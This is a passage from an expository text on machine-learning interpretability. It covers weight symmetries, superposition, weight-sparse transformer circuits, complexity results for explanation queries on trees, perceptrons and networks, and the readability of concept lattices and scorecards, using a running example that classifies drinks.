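| Rescaled | ReLU(10 alcoholic − 10 sparkling) | ReLU(0.5 sparkling − 0.5 alcoholic) | 0.1 unit 1 + 2 unit 2 |
| Other units | ReLU(alcoholic + sparkling) | ReLU(alcoholic + sparkling − 1) | unit 1 − 2 unit 2 |

Swapping the units changes only the positions of the weights. Two units have only two possible orders, but a layer of thirty has about 2.7 × 10³², so nobody can compare two trained networks by matching the seventh unit of one with the seventh unit of the other. Rescaling works because multiplying a sum by a positive number before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying the result afterwards. One can therefore make the weights going into a unit as large as one likes and shrink the weight going out to match. Both changes are harmless once a reader knows about them. Putting every unit on a common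 scale is easy, and the original network is fairly readable, since one unit stands for "alcoholic but not sparkling" and the other for "sparkling but not alcoholic".

The last row is more troublesome, because its units stand for different things from those in the original network. Unit 1 counts how many of the two features a drink has, and unit 2 detects when it has both. No reordering or rescaling turns this network into the original, and the training data can't be used to choose between them, since both classify every possible drink the same way. Someone who worked out what each unit does in both networks would give two correct but quite different accounts of the same classifier.

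Without ReLU, the weights can vary even more without changing the network's behavior. Elhage and colleagues describe how one could apply a random linear transformation to the numbers a language model uses to represent words, then undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, though none of the numbers would mean what they did before. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately, which gives some reason to hope that individual units in a ReLU layer will correspond to features a person could name.

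### More features than units

In practice, a single unit often doesn't stand for a single feature. A network may instead use a *distributed representation*, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for a feature and each unit takes part in many patterns. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens because a network can gain by representing more features than it has units, even though it occasionally confuses them. They call this *superposition*.

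None of the seven drinks in the table is both alcoholic and caffeinic, so a network can store both features in a single number, "alcoholic" minus "caffeinic". The number is +1 for wine, −1 for coffee and 0 for herb tea. Applying ReLU to it recovers "alcoholic", and applying ReLU to its negative recovers "caffeinic", without any error on the seven drinks. But Irish coffee has both features, so its number is also 0, and the network treats it like herb tea.

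Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements by itself. They generated artificial inputs consisting of *n* features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze each input *x* into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was

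x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is the matrix of weights that does the squeezing, Wᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side, and b is a list of biases. Each column of W gives the direction in which the network stores one feature. Errors counted for more on features that the experimenters had marked as important.

When the network had two numbers to represent five features, how many it stored depended on their sparsity, the share of the time each feature was absent. When all the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, like alcohol and caffeine above. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

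The pentagon is worthwhile because the network can usually remove the interference between features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with the value 1 also produces a false value of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31. Interference becomes a problem when several features are active together, but at 90% sparsity that happens in only about 8% of inputs. Without ReLU, superposition is never worthwhile, because negative interference then does as much damage as positive.

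These were tiny networks with invented data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which findings would carry over to real networks. Later work has supported parts of the account. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar toy models with 1,000 features and again found that a model stores each feature either almost fully or hardly at all. It also found that weight decay, a training setting that controls the size of the weights, changes how much superposition there is, so the amount depends partly on how the trainer sets it.

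In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons (hidden units), only 8 of which could be active at a time. All twenty neurons they inspected by hand responded to something a person could name, such as planning verbs or loud noises. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's layers. Each new neuron drew 80% of its response from about 150 of the original ones. One new neuron mixed four unrelated functions, including one related to body parts and another to expressions of time.

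This is good evidence that compressing a readable layer produces neurons with mixed meanings, but weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because Korznikov and colleagues built the readable layer first. It is still a hypothesis that a network nobody compressed also approximates some larger, tidier one.

Somewhat more encouragingly, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptrons, which are built like the two-unit network above, were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are second networks trained to rewrite the first one's activity as a few active features, and many researchers had turned to them after concluding that single neurons were the wrong place to look. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause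 an output. Each neuron need not have a single meaning, since a short list of neurons may account for one output while every neuron on it also contributes to others.

### Scores that a person can add up

Some weighted sums are still easy to read. Perceptron A is equivalent to a scoring system that a waiter could use: one point for alcohol, one point for caffeine, and the answer is yes if the total is at least one. Doctors have long used similar scores, such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or brief stroke-like attack. These five yes-or-no items have only 32 possible combinations, so all the scores would fit on a single page.

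Even C becomes easier to judge in this form. With its numbers doubled, a drink starts with one point, loses two if it is hot and two if it is sparkling, and gains two if it contains alcohol and two if it contains caffeine. A drink with none of these features keeps its one point and is therefore classified as a yes, which is plainly wrong. A reader can find this mistake because there are few items and the arithmetic is simple. The same mistake in the bias of a model with four thousand weights would be much harder to find.

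A score can explain a particular answer, but the warnings about correlated features still apply to anyone who wants to learn more than that from it. B is also a good scoring system (start with one point, subtract two if the drink is nonalcoholic, add two for caffeine), but a reader who took its points as a list of what matters would leave out alcohol. Rounding the weights of an existing model does not always produce a usable score. If two features each have a weight of 1.4 and the threshold is 2.5, having both is enough for a yes, but it no longer is once the weights are rounded to 1. Looking for whole-number points from the start and checking them against the data is safer.

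### Networks with most weights at zero

A short score is a weighted sum in which nearly all weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried the same remedy on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first and gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections is unlikely to mix many features.

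To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program searched for a *circuit*, a small set of the model's parts that could do the task alone. It froze every other part at its average value and counted the remaining connections. At the same level of performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well.

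One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to where the closing mark belongs. The circuit is about as easy to follow as the drinks network.

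In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If that is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because one can get a small circuit without understanding the model.

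Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, showed how. Using models trained on simple stories, he found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. Then he pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned any such thing. (The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10.)

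Some of the circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. One task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ___", where the pronoun has to match the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have used the shortcut. Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. His version of the pruning set the removed parts to zero instead of their average, and he suspects that averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

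Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They switched off one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short test to identify those places, such as "the word is 'import' or 'from'", and they checked the test on new text. By their strictest measure, such tests held up for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

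Sparsity helps a great deal, but most of the remaining weights still have no description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their tests can only refer to nearby words, so some weights may have a clear role that the tests cannot express. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Comparing circuits between models is also hard. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to take steps in simple logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to use mostly the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, most of the overlap disappeared.

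Gao and colleagues estimate that their models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this problem as unsolved. Limiting how many neurons are active may take less computation than limiting how many weights are nonzero. The children's-story model of Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model that predicted text equally well. However, it has only five layers, and they note that it is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

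## Can the difference in readability be proved?

The evidence so far comes from a few particular perceptrons and networks. It fits the common belief that trees and weighted sums are easier to interpret than neural networks, but it can't establish this for every model of these kinds. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to settle the matter by proof. It considers how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a model's decisions, rather than whether a person understands the model. If a question can be answered quickly for every model in one class but not for every model in another, the paper calls the first class more *c-interpretable* for that question, where the "c" stands for "computational complexity".

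### Four questions about a cola

Barceló and colleagues call these questions *explainability queries*, and they assume that every feature is yes-or-no. They analyse four:

- *Minimum change*: can one change the input's class by changing at most *k* of its features?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: a sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that fixes its class whatever the other features are. Does the input have one with at most *k* features?
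- *Checking a sufficient reason*: is this particular set of feature values a sufficient reason?
- *Counting completions*: if one knows only some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest get a yes?

Cola is nonalcoholic, caffeinic and sparkling. Perceptron A, which uses only "alcoholic" and "caffeinic", gives every caffeinic drink a total of at least +1, so the minimum sufficient reason for cola's yes is "caffeinic". Perceptron C also subtracts one point each for "hot" and "sparkling". Under C, "caffeinic" alone is not enough, because a hot, sparkling, caffeinic drink without alcohol has a total of −0.5. The minimum sufficient reason is "caffeinic and not hot", which guarantees a total of at least +0.5.

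The minimum change is a single feature under both perceptrons. Under A, the only such change is removing the caffeine, but under C, heating the cola also works. Either query would show a reader that C uses temperature, which has nothing to do with the label.

The same warning applies, in a milder form, when we count cases. If we know only that a drink is caffeinic, the other four features can be filled in 16 ways. A outputs yes for all 16, and C for 14.

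### Five levels of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger, which here means as the model gets bigger. The results use five classes:

- **P** contains the problems that some method solves in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Researchers usually treat these as the tractable ones.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Minimum change is in NP for any model that runs quickly, because the changed input is itself the proof.
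- **coNP** is the same with a short proof for every no. To show that some features are not a sufficient reason, one counterexample is enough.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains problems with two layers: is there a choice that works against every possible response? For a network, the minimum sufficient reason has this form, since one wants a small set of features for which every setting of the others leaves the class unchanged.
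- **#P** contains the problems of counting how many solutions there are.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a method that solves the complete problems of the last four classes quickly in every case, and most researchers believe that none exists. But nobody has proved even that P and NP differ, so every comparison below depends on unproved assumptions about how the classes differ.

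These are the results of Barceló and colleagues:

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. The one hardness result in their column already holds for ordinary trees.

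A tree can make it easy to find the minimum change that would reclassify an input. Suppose a tree tests "alcoholic" first and, if the answer is no, "caffeinic". A program can go through the endpoints of the opposite class and count how many of cola's features would have to change to reach each one. The only "no" endpoint is for drinks that are neither alcoholic nor caffeinic. Cola is caffeinic but not alcoholic, so one feature would have to change. Diagrams can have too many paths to list, so the program instead works upwards from the endpoints and records at each test the fewest changes needed below it.

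Networks are hard because they can encode puzzles. Suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, with a guard at one end or the other of every corridor. This is an NP-complete problem known as vertex cover. To turn it into a network, use one feature for each junction (guard or no guard) and one hidden unit for each corridor:

ReLU(1 − first end − second end)

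The unit has the value 1 if both ends are empty and 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if all these units are 0. It answers no for an empty museum, and the smallest change that produces a yes is the smallest adequate set of guards. A quick method for finding the minimum change in every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. Barceló and colleagues base their proof on the same problem.

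### Neither trees nor perceptrons come out ahead

The first and last columns of the table support the common belief, since every query is harder for networks than for decision diagrams. The middle column shows that perceptrons do better than decision diagrams on minimum sufficient reasons but worse on counting, so neither of these two classes is more c-interpretable across all queries.

Sufficient reasons are easy to find for perceptrons because each feature contributes separately to the total. A program can rank the input's feature values by how much they support the answer, then fix them in that order until no values of the remaining features can change the answer. For cola under C, "caffeinic" and "not hot" each add one point of support and no other feature value adds any, so the program stops after fixing those two.

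A tree has no such ranking, because the importance of one feature depends on which others are already fixed. The path to a decision can also include features that aren't needed to explain it. In the drinks tree, cola's path is "not alcoholic, caffeinic", but "caffeinic" is enough, since an alcoholic drink would get a yes anyway. Any one set of features is easy to check against a tree, but a large tree has too many sets to check.

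Counting the inputs that a classifier accepts is easier for a decision tree than for a perceptron. In the drinks tree, the "alcoholic" endpoint leaves four features untested, so it covers 16 combinations. The "not alcoholic, caffeinic" endpoint covers another 8, so the tree classifies 24 of the 32 possible combinations as "yes". For a perceptron, the same task amounts to counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-complete.

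This last result is limited, because the difficult cases need weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can count quickly by going through the features one at a time and recording how many combinations lead to each total. Scores such as CHADS₂, which gives one or two points per item, are therefore easy on all four queries. For weights with many digits, a fast method can approximate the count as closely as needed. Under the usual assumptions, neither method works for neural networks.

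Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones. Ordinary complexity classes don't distinguish the two, because every query already reaches its maximum difficulty with a few layers. They therefore used *parameterized complexity*, a finer theory of whether a problem stays manageable when one part of it, such as the number of features to be changed, is small. With some limits on the precision of the weights, they showed that minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Because these depths are so far apart, the proof doesn't show that each added layer makes a network harder to explain.

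### Questions about the whole model

All four queries concern a single input or part of one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends them to the whole model. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values fix the class of every input. For perceptron A, the smallest such set is {"alcoholic", "caffeinic"}. For C, it contains every feature except "nonalcoholic".

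A single input can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons, meaning ones from which no feature can be dropped. But Bassan and colleagues proved that a model whose answer varies at all has exactly one minimal global reason. A program can find it by going through the features in any order and dropping each one that is unnecessary. The dropped features never affect the model's answer.

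Some of the earlier results reverse when the question is about the whole model instead of one input. For decision diagrams, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for one input but in P for the whole model. For perceptrons, it is in P for one input but coNP-complete for the whole model, which is as hard as for networks. Perceptrons therefore have an advantage over networks on sufficient reasons only for single decisions.

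A feature can have a nonzero weight and still never affect a perceptron's answer. Suppose a perceptron answers yes if the total is above 25, one feature has a weight of 1, and all the other weights are multiples of 10. The others can add up to 20 or 30 but never to 25, so the feature with a weight of 1 never matters. When the weights are less regular, a program has to find out whether any combination of the other features comes close enough to the threshold for this one to change the answer. That is a version of the subset-sum problem, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

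Even for networks, it is easy to answer the local question of whether a feature belongs to every sufficient reason for a decision. It does exactly when changing that feature alone would change the class, so running the network once more is enough. To find global reasons in networks, Bassan and colleagues suggest using verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network never behaves in a certain way. The number of verifier calls this takes grows only in proportion to the number of features, while finding the smallest reason for a single decision may take exponentially many.

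### Ruling out impossible drinks

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of features, even impossible ones such as a drink that is both alcoholic and nonalcoholic. So although perceptrons A and B agree on every possible drink, A's minimum sufficient reason for wine is "alcoholic", while B's is the missing cross under "nonalcoholic". C's reason for cola includes "not hot" only because hot sparkling drinks are counted. Without them, "caffeinic" is enough, and heating the cola is no longer an acceptable change.

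*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) formalised this by adding a second classifier, a detector that accepts only realistic inputs. The explanation then has to hold only for inputs the detector accepts. In practice, the detector is often more complicated than the classifier. For example, it may be easy to tell a picture of a 0 from a picture of a 1, but much harder to recognise every picture that shows neither.

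If the detector is a neural network, minimum change, minimum sufficient reasons and counting all become as hard for trees and perceptrons as they are for networks. A tree with another tree as its detector keeps its advantage, because attaching a copy of the detector to each endpoint produces a single tree. Perceptrons can't be combined in this way, and minimum change for a perceptron goes from P to NP-complete when the detector is also a perceptron. One perceptron can require a weighted sum to be at least some number while the other requires it to be at most that number, so a program has to find an input whose sum equals the number exactly, which is the subset-sum problem again.

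The 2020 results therefore depend on treating every combination of features as possible, which is rarely true of real tables. But restricting the inputs can hide which features a classifier uses. If hot sparkling drinks are excluded, the reason for cola is the same under C as under A, so the reader no longer learns that C takes temperature into account.

### Votes and curves

The same problem arises when two perceptrons vote. An *ensemble* is a group of models that decides by vote. The best-known kind is the random forest, which consists of many decision trees. If an ensemble of two perceptrons answers yes only when both vote yes, one can again set a lower limit and the other an upper limit.

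Bassan, Amir and colleagues proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) that all four queries are as hard to answer for ensembles of trees and ensembles of perceptrons as for neural networks, even if every member is very small. Two perceptrons are enough to make the minimum change query NP-complete, and five are enough to make the minimum sufficient reason query Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Small groups of trees are easier to analyze. Each input ends at one endpoint in each tree, so a program can go through the combinations of endpoints. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but ten such trees have 10²⁰. For any fixed number of trees, minimum change, checking and counting are in P, though the exponent in the running time grows with the number of trees. Finding a minimum sufficient reason, however, is NP-complete even for one tree. Bassan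 and colleagues conclude that someone who wants explanations should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. This is sound advice for reducing computing time, but a person may well find a deep tree harder to follow.

Generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, are another kind of composite. The curves may be made of simple polynomial pieces or come from small neural networks or groups of trees. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), whether this choice matters depends on the inputs. If each feature has only a few possible values, a program can run each component on all of them and store the results in a short table. A neural network that scores age in five bands, for example, can be replaced by five numbers. Minimum change, minimum sufficient reasons and checking are then all in P, whatever the components are. If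 the features can take any value in a wide range, the three queries remain in P for polynomial curves, but with neural networks or groups of trees, minimum change is NP-complete and the other two are at least coNP-hard.

How hard a model is to explain therefore depends on how its features are recorded as well as on its type. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz recommend sorting values into bands and rounding the coefficients. They also found that, with a few values per feature or with polynomial curves, computing Shapley values (each feature's share of the credit) is in P for the score but #P-complete for the yes-or-no decision made by comparing the score with a threshold.

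### Why rules can be harder than trees

Rules do worse than trees by this measure, although they look at least as simple. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) studied *decision sets*, in which every rule leads to the same class and inputs that match no rule get the opposite class. The rule behind the label in the drinks table has this form. They also studied *decision lists*, in which the first rule that applies determines the class.

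For a single tree, a program can quickly find the minimum change and a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, though a smaller sufficient reason may exist. For decision sets and lists, finding the minimum change is NP-hard and finding such a reason is coNP-hard, even if no rule has more than three conditions.

Rules are harder to check than a tree because they can overlap. Every input reaches exactly one endpoint of a tree, so a program can check each endpoint separately. With rules, several may apply to the same input, and the default applies when none do. To check whether a partial description guarantees a yes, a program has to determine whether the description can be completed in a way that matches none of the rules. With many rules, this is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always true.

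The work is manageable if there are few rules. For minimum change, it is also manageable if both the rules and the change are short. Checking is hard only if the rules mention absent features as well as present ones. The lattice classifier avoids this difficulty if every drink that fits none of its positive hypotheses gets a no. Those hypotheses, such as "nonalcoholic and caffeinic", mention only present features, so one can check a reason for a yes by assuming that all the unknown features are absent.

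### Reasons that usually hold

Under C, "caffeinic" fails as a sufficient reason for cola because of 2 combinations out of 16. A looser definition would accept it, requiring only that the class stay the same with at least a given probability, such as 80%, when the other features vary. Under this definition, however, adding a feature can weaken a reason. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, A outputs yes with a probability of 75% when no features are known, but 50% when we add that cola isn't alcoholic. A program therefore can't establish that a reason is minimal just by checking that no single feature can be dropped. Finding a minimal one is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

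*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats all these kinds of explanation as the single problem of finding a small set of features for which some probability is high enough. It proves that the strange behaviour disappears when the probability is averaged over all inputs, because extra features never lower the average. As a result, a program can find a minimal global reason for a tree in polynomial time if the features vary independently. It can do the same for any model, including a neural network, if a fixed list of recorded cases replaces all possible inputs. The corresponding reasons for single decisions remain NP-hard to find.

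This removes much of the difficulty that the 2024 results showed for global reasons in networks, but only by giving a weaker guarantee. Perceptrons A, B and C agree on all seven drinks, so if those are the recorded cases, the method must give the same global reasons for all three and could not reveal that C gets still water wrong.

### Hard to compute and hard to read

A hardness result concerns the worst models in a class, and the models people need to explain may be easier. The two-unit drinks network from the last section is in the hardest column of the table, but it has only five features, so a person can answer every query by trying all 32 combinations. A computer can do the same with 30 features, which have about a billion combinations, but not with 100. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their framework and call for measures that better reflect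 how hard models are to explain in practice.

Researchers also have tools for problems that are hard in theory. They have rewritten tree ensembles as logical formulas or systems of inequalities and passed the queries to general-purpose solvers, which can often solve large problems that are far from the worst case. If the usual assumptions are right, no method is quick for every network or ensemble, but a bank only needs one that works on its own model.

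The results also measure computing time relative to the size of the model, which can make comparisons between classes misleading. For example, a classifier that answers yes if an input has at least 10 of 19 features can be written as a perceptron with 19 equal weights and a threshold, which is easy to read. The smallest equivalent decision tree has 184,756 endpoints. Counting completions is in P for this tree, as for all trees, but only because the time allowed grows with the tree.

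The same classifier shows that an easily computed answer may not help much. An input with all 19 features has 92,378 minimum sufficient reasons, since any ten features are enough. A program can produce one immediately, but a list of ten features is less informative than the rule "at least 10 of 19" and doesn't show that other lists would work equally well. With thousands of features, a minimum sufficient reason may also be too long for anyone to take in.

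Hard queries are therefore better evidence about readability than easy ones. If no program can quickly answer a question about every large model of some kind, a person probably can't read the answer off such models either. But a program can answer a query in a second about a tree that nobody could follow, and only studies with human readers can show when trees become too hard to follow.

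## When do lattices, trees and rules become unreadable?

The lattice of the seven drinks has eleven concepts and fits on one page. A slightly larger table can have a lattice too big for anyone to read, even if the table itself is small enough to memorize.

### Twenty rows, a million concepts

If each of five drinks has all but one of five features, and no two drinks lack the same feature, then every set of features is the intent of a concept. The concept for a given set contains the drinks that lack a feature outside the set. These drinks all have every feature in the set, and each feature outside it is missing from one of them, so the set is exactly what they share. Five features have 2⁵ subsets, so the lattice has 32 concepts. A table of this kind with *n* drinks and *n* features has 2ⁿ concepts.

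| Features | Cells in the table | Concepts in the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |

Data that is simple to describe as a table can be unreadable as a lattice. Reading the last lattice aloud at one concept per second would take twelve days, but a single sentence describes all 400 cells of its table. The table's canonical base is also empty, because no combination of features implies another feature.

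Real tables are rarely this extreme. If no drink has more than three features, each drink contributes at most eight intents (the subsets of its features), so a thousand such drinks have at most 8,001 concepts, including the bottom concept, which contains no drinks. Kwuida and Ignatov therefore restrict the direct use of lattice methods on large datasets to tables with few features or few crosses.

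It is hard to tell from a table how large its lattice will be. Sergei Kuznetsov proved in 2001 that counting a table's concepts is #P-complete, which puts it in the same class as counting the inputs that a neural network accepts. This matters less in practice, because a program can list the concepts one at a time without long waits in between. Someone who can cope with a hundred concepts can have the program stop at the hundred and first, since the lattice is then known to be too large for them.

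### Smaller lattices with missing categories

The usual remedy is to show only some of the concepts. An *iceberg lattice* keeps those that cover at least a minimum number of objects, which are the general categories at the top of the lattice. Data miners do much the same when they look for products that many customers buy together.

If we require at least three drinks per concept, only four of the eleven concepts remain: the one with all seven drinks, "nonalcoholic", "sparkling" and "alcoholic". "Caffeinic" disappears because only coffee and cola have it, although the label depends on it. The problem is worse when the interesting cases are rare. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) uses a set of 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. An iceberg lattice that keeps only categories with at least 1% of the payments would leave out every category that consists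 only of frauds.

*Stability* is a way of choosing concepts by how well they survive the loss of some objects. For a concept with extent A and intent B, it is

(number of subsets C of A for which C′ = B) / (number of subsets of A)

If we toss a coin for each drink in the extent to decide whether to keep it, the stability is the probability that the remaining drinks still share exactly the features in B. According to Kwuida and Ignatov, researchers first used stability to rank the hypotheses of the JSM method, much as one might test a model by retraining it on part of the data.

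The concept "alcoholic, sparkling" contains beer and champagne. Their rows are identical, so the concept is lost only if both are removed, and its stability is 3/4. The concept "nonalcoholic, caffeinic" contains coffee and cola. It is lost if either is removed, because coffee alone would add "hot" to the shared features and cola alone would add "sparkling", so its stability is only 1/4. The JSM classifier uses this concept to recognise drinks with caffeine, yet its stability is the lowest in the lattice. The concept "alcoholic, sparkling" has one of the highest values, although it is unrelated to the label.

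Low stability suggests that a category rests on little evidence, but it also depends on which rows someone entered. If we add black tea, which has the same features as coffee, and an energy drink with the same features as cola, the stability of "nonalcoholic, caffeinic" rises from 0.25 to 0.56, while the lattice stays the same.

### Cutting numbers into categories

Lattices need yes-or-no features, so someone has to convert every numeric column first. Kwuida and Ignatov turn the four columns of their credit-scoring table (gender, age, education and salary) into eleven yes-or-no features, such as "young", "middle" and "old". The conversion also discards the order of the ages, because the new table doesn't record that "middle" falls between "young" and "old".

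Features such as "at least 30" and "at most 30", defined for every age in the table, preserve the order of the ages. Each range of ages, such as 31 to 44, then produces its own concept. A single column with 100 different values has 5,050 such ranges.

Fewer cut points keep the lattice small but make the choice of cut points more important. Beer sold as nonalcoholic often contains up to 0.5% alcohol, so it may count as alcoholic with a cut at 0.1% but not with a cut at 1%. The column has the same name in both cases, so a reader of the rule can't tell where the cut is unless somebody writes it down.

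Lumadjeng and colleagues measured how much simplifying a formula can worsen its predictions. They started from a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 features, each raised to a learned power. Anyone can see the whole formula, but it is tiring to read and hard to explain. They scored its predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and, on these loans, about 0.10 for random guessing. Reducing the formula to six or seven features lowered the score only from 0.886 to 0.885. Replacing each remaining number with a yes-or-no condition worth a few points lowered it to 0.329.

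The result is not a fair test of scorecards in general, because Lumadjeng and colleagues cut every numeric feature at its median to isolate the effect of cutting, not to find the best scorecard. Better cut points, or several per feature, would presumably lose less. However, they also tried keeping the numbers and discarding the features' relative weights, and this version scored 0.642. On these loans, knowing the size of each number mattered more than knowing its exact weight.

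Simplifying a formula can also change which features decide a case. One shortened formula for detecting fraudulent purchases used four features: how widely the buyer's internet address was shared (the address count), how widely the buyer's device was shared (the device count), the buyer's sex and the value of the purchase. Going from the lowest to the highest address count multiplies the formula's result by almost 50, while sex changes it by about 7%. The scorecard made from this formula gives 5 points for a high address count and 2 for a high device count. Sex and a low purchase value get 1 point each, because every condition has to get at least one. The scorecard flags a purchase at 8 points. The two counts add up to only 7, so when both are high, the buyer's sex can decide whether the purchase is flagged.

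An even simpler version gives one point per condition and flags a purchase only if all four hold. It never flags a buyer of the other sex, however suspicious the rest of the purchase is. Both versions are much easier to read than the formula, and a reader would notice the role of sex at once. But a reader who took either version as a summary of the original model would badly misunderstand that model.

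### Conditions that a decision doesn't need

People often measure a tree's size by its depth and number of endpoints. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that the number of endpoints is also the number of rules one can read off the tree. These counts don't measure how hard each test is to understand. *Literati* (2026) describes trees whose tests can be more complicated than a comparison with a single threshold. On one dataset, such a tree needed 20 endpoints to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. It has half as many rules, but each one takes longer to understand.

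A path can also contain more tests than are needed to justify the decision, as cola's path through the drinks tree showed. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza and Ignatiev, 2022) proves that for some classifiers every possible tree has such paths, and that there is no limit to how many unnecessary tests they can contain.

For example, suppose a tree decides whether a food label needs a warning, and any of twenty allergens is enough to require one. The tree has to test all twenty before it can conclude that a product is free of allergens. If it tests for peanuts last, the path for a product that contains only peanuts has twenty conditions, nineteen for the absent allergens and one for peanuts, even though the last condition alone is enough to require the warning. Rearranging the tree only changes which allergen comes last.

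Izza and Ignatiev found unneeded conditions in trees from several learning algorithms and in many published trees. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) lists eleven books and surveys whose example trees have them, and works through a tree from another textbook that classifies drawings as crosses or circles by two numbers, *x* and *y*. If *y* is above 0.73, the tree gives one class. Otherwise it tests *x*, and gives the same class again if *x* is above 0.64 and the other class if not. The middle path therefore reads "*y* at most 0.73 and *x* above 0.64", but the condition on *x* is enough. (The paper names *x* as the irrelevant feature here, which must be a slip, because *x* separates the two lower endpoints.)

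Software can quickly remove unnecessary conditions from a path. It leaves out one condition at a time and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every endpoint with a different class. If they do, the condition stays out.

Izza and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if being interpretable means giving short explanations. This seems too strict for small trees. A path with extra conditions still correctly describes how the tree reached its answer, and a reader who has the whole tree can often find the shorter reason. The problem is more serious for a reader who has only the path, because nothing in it shows which conditions matter.

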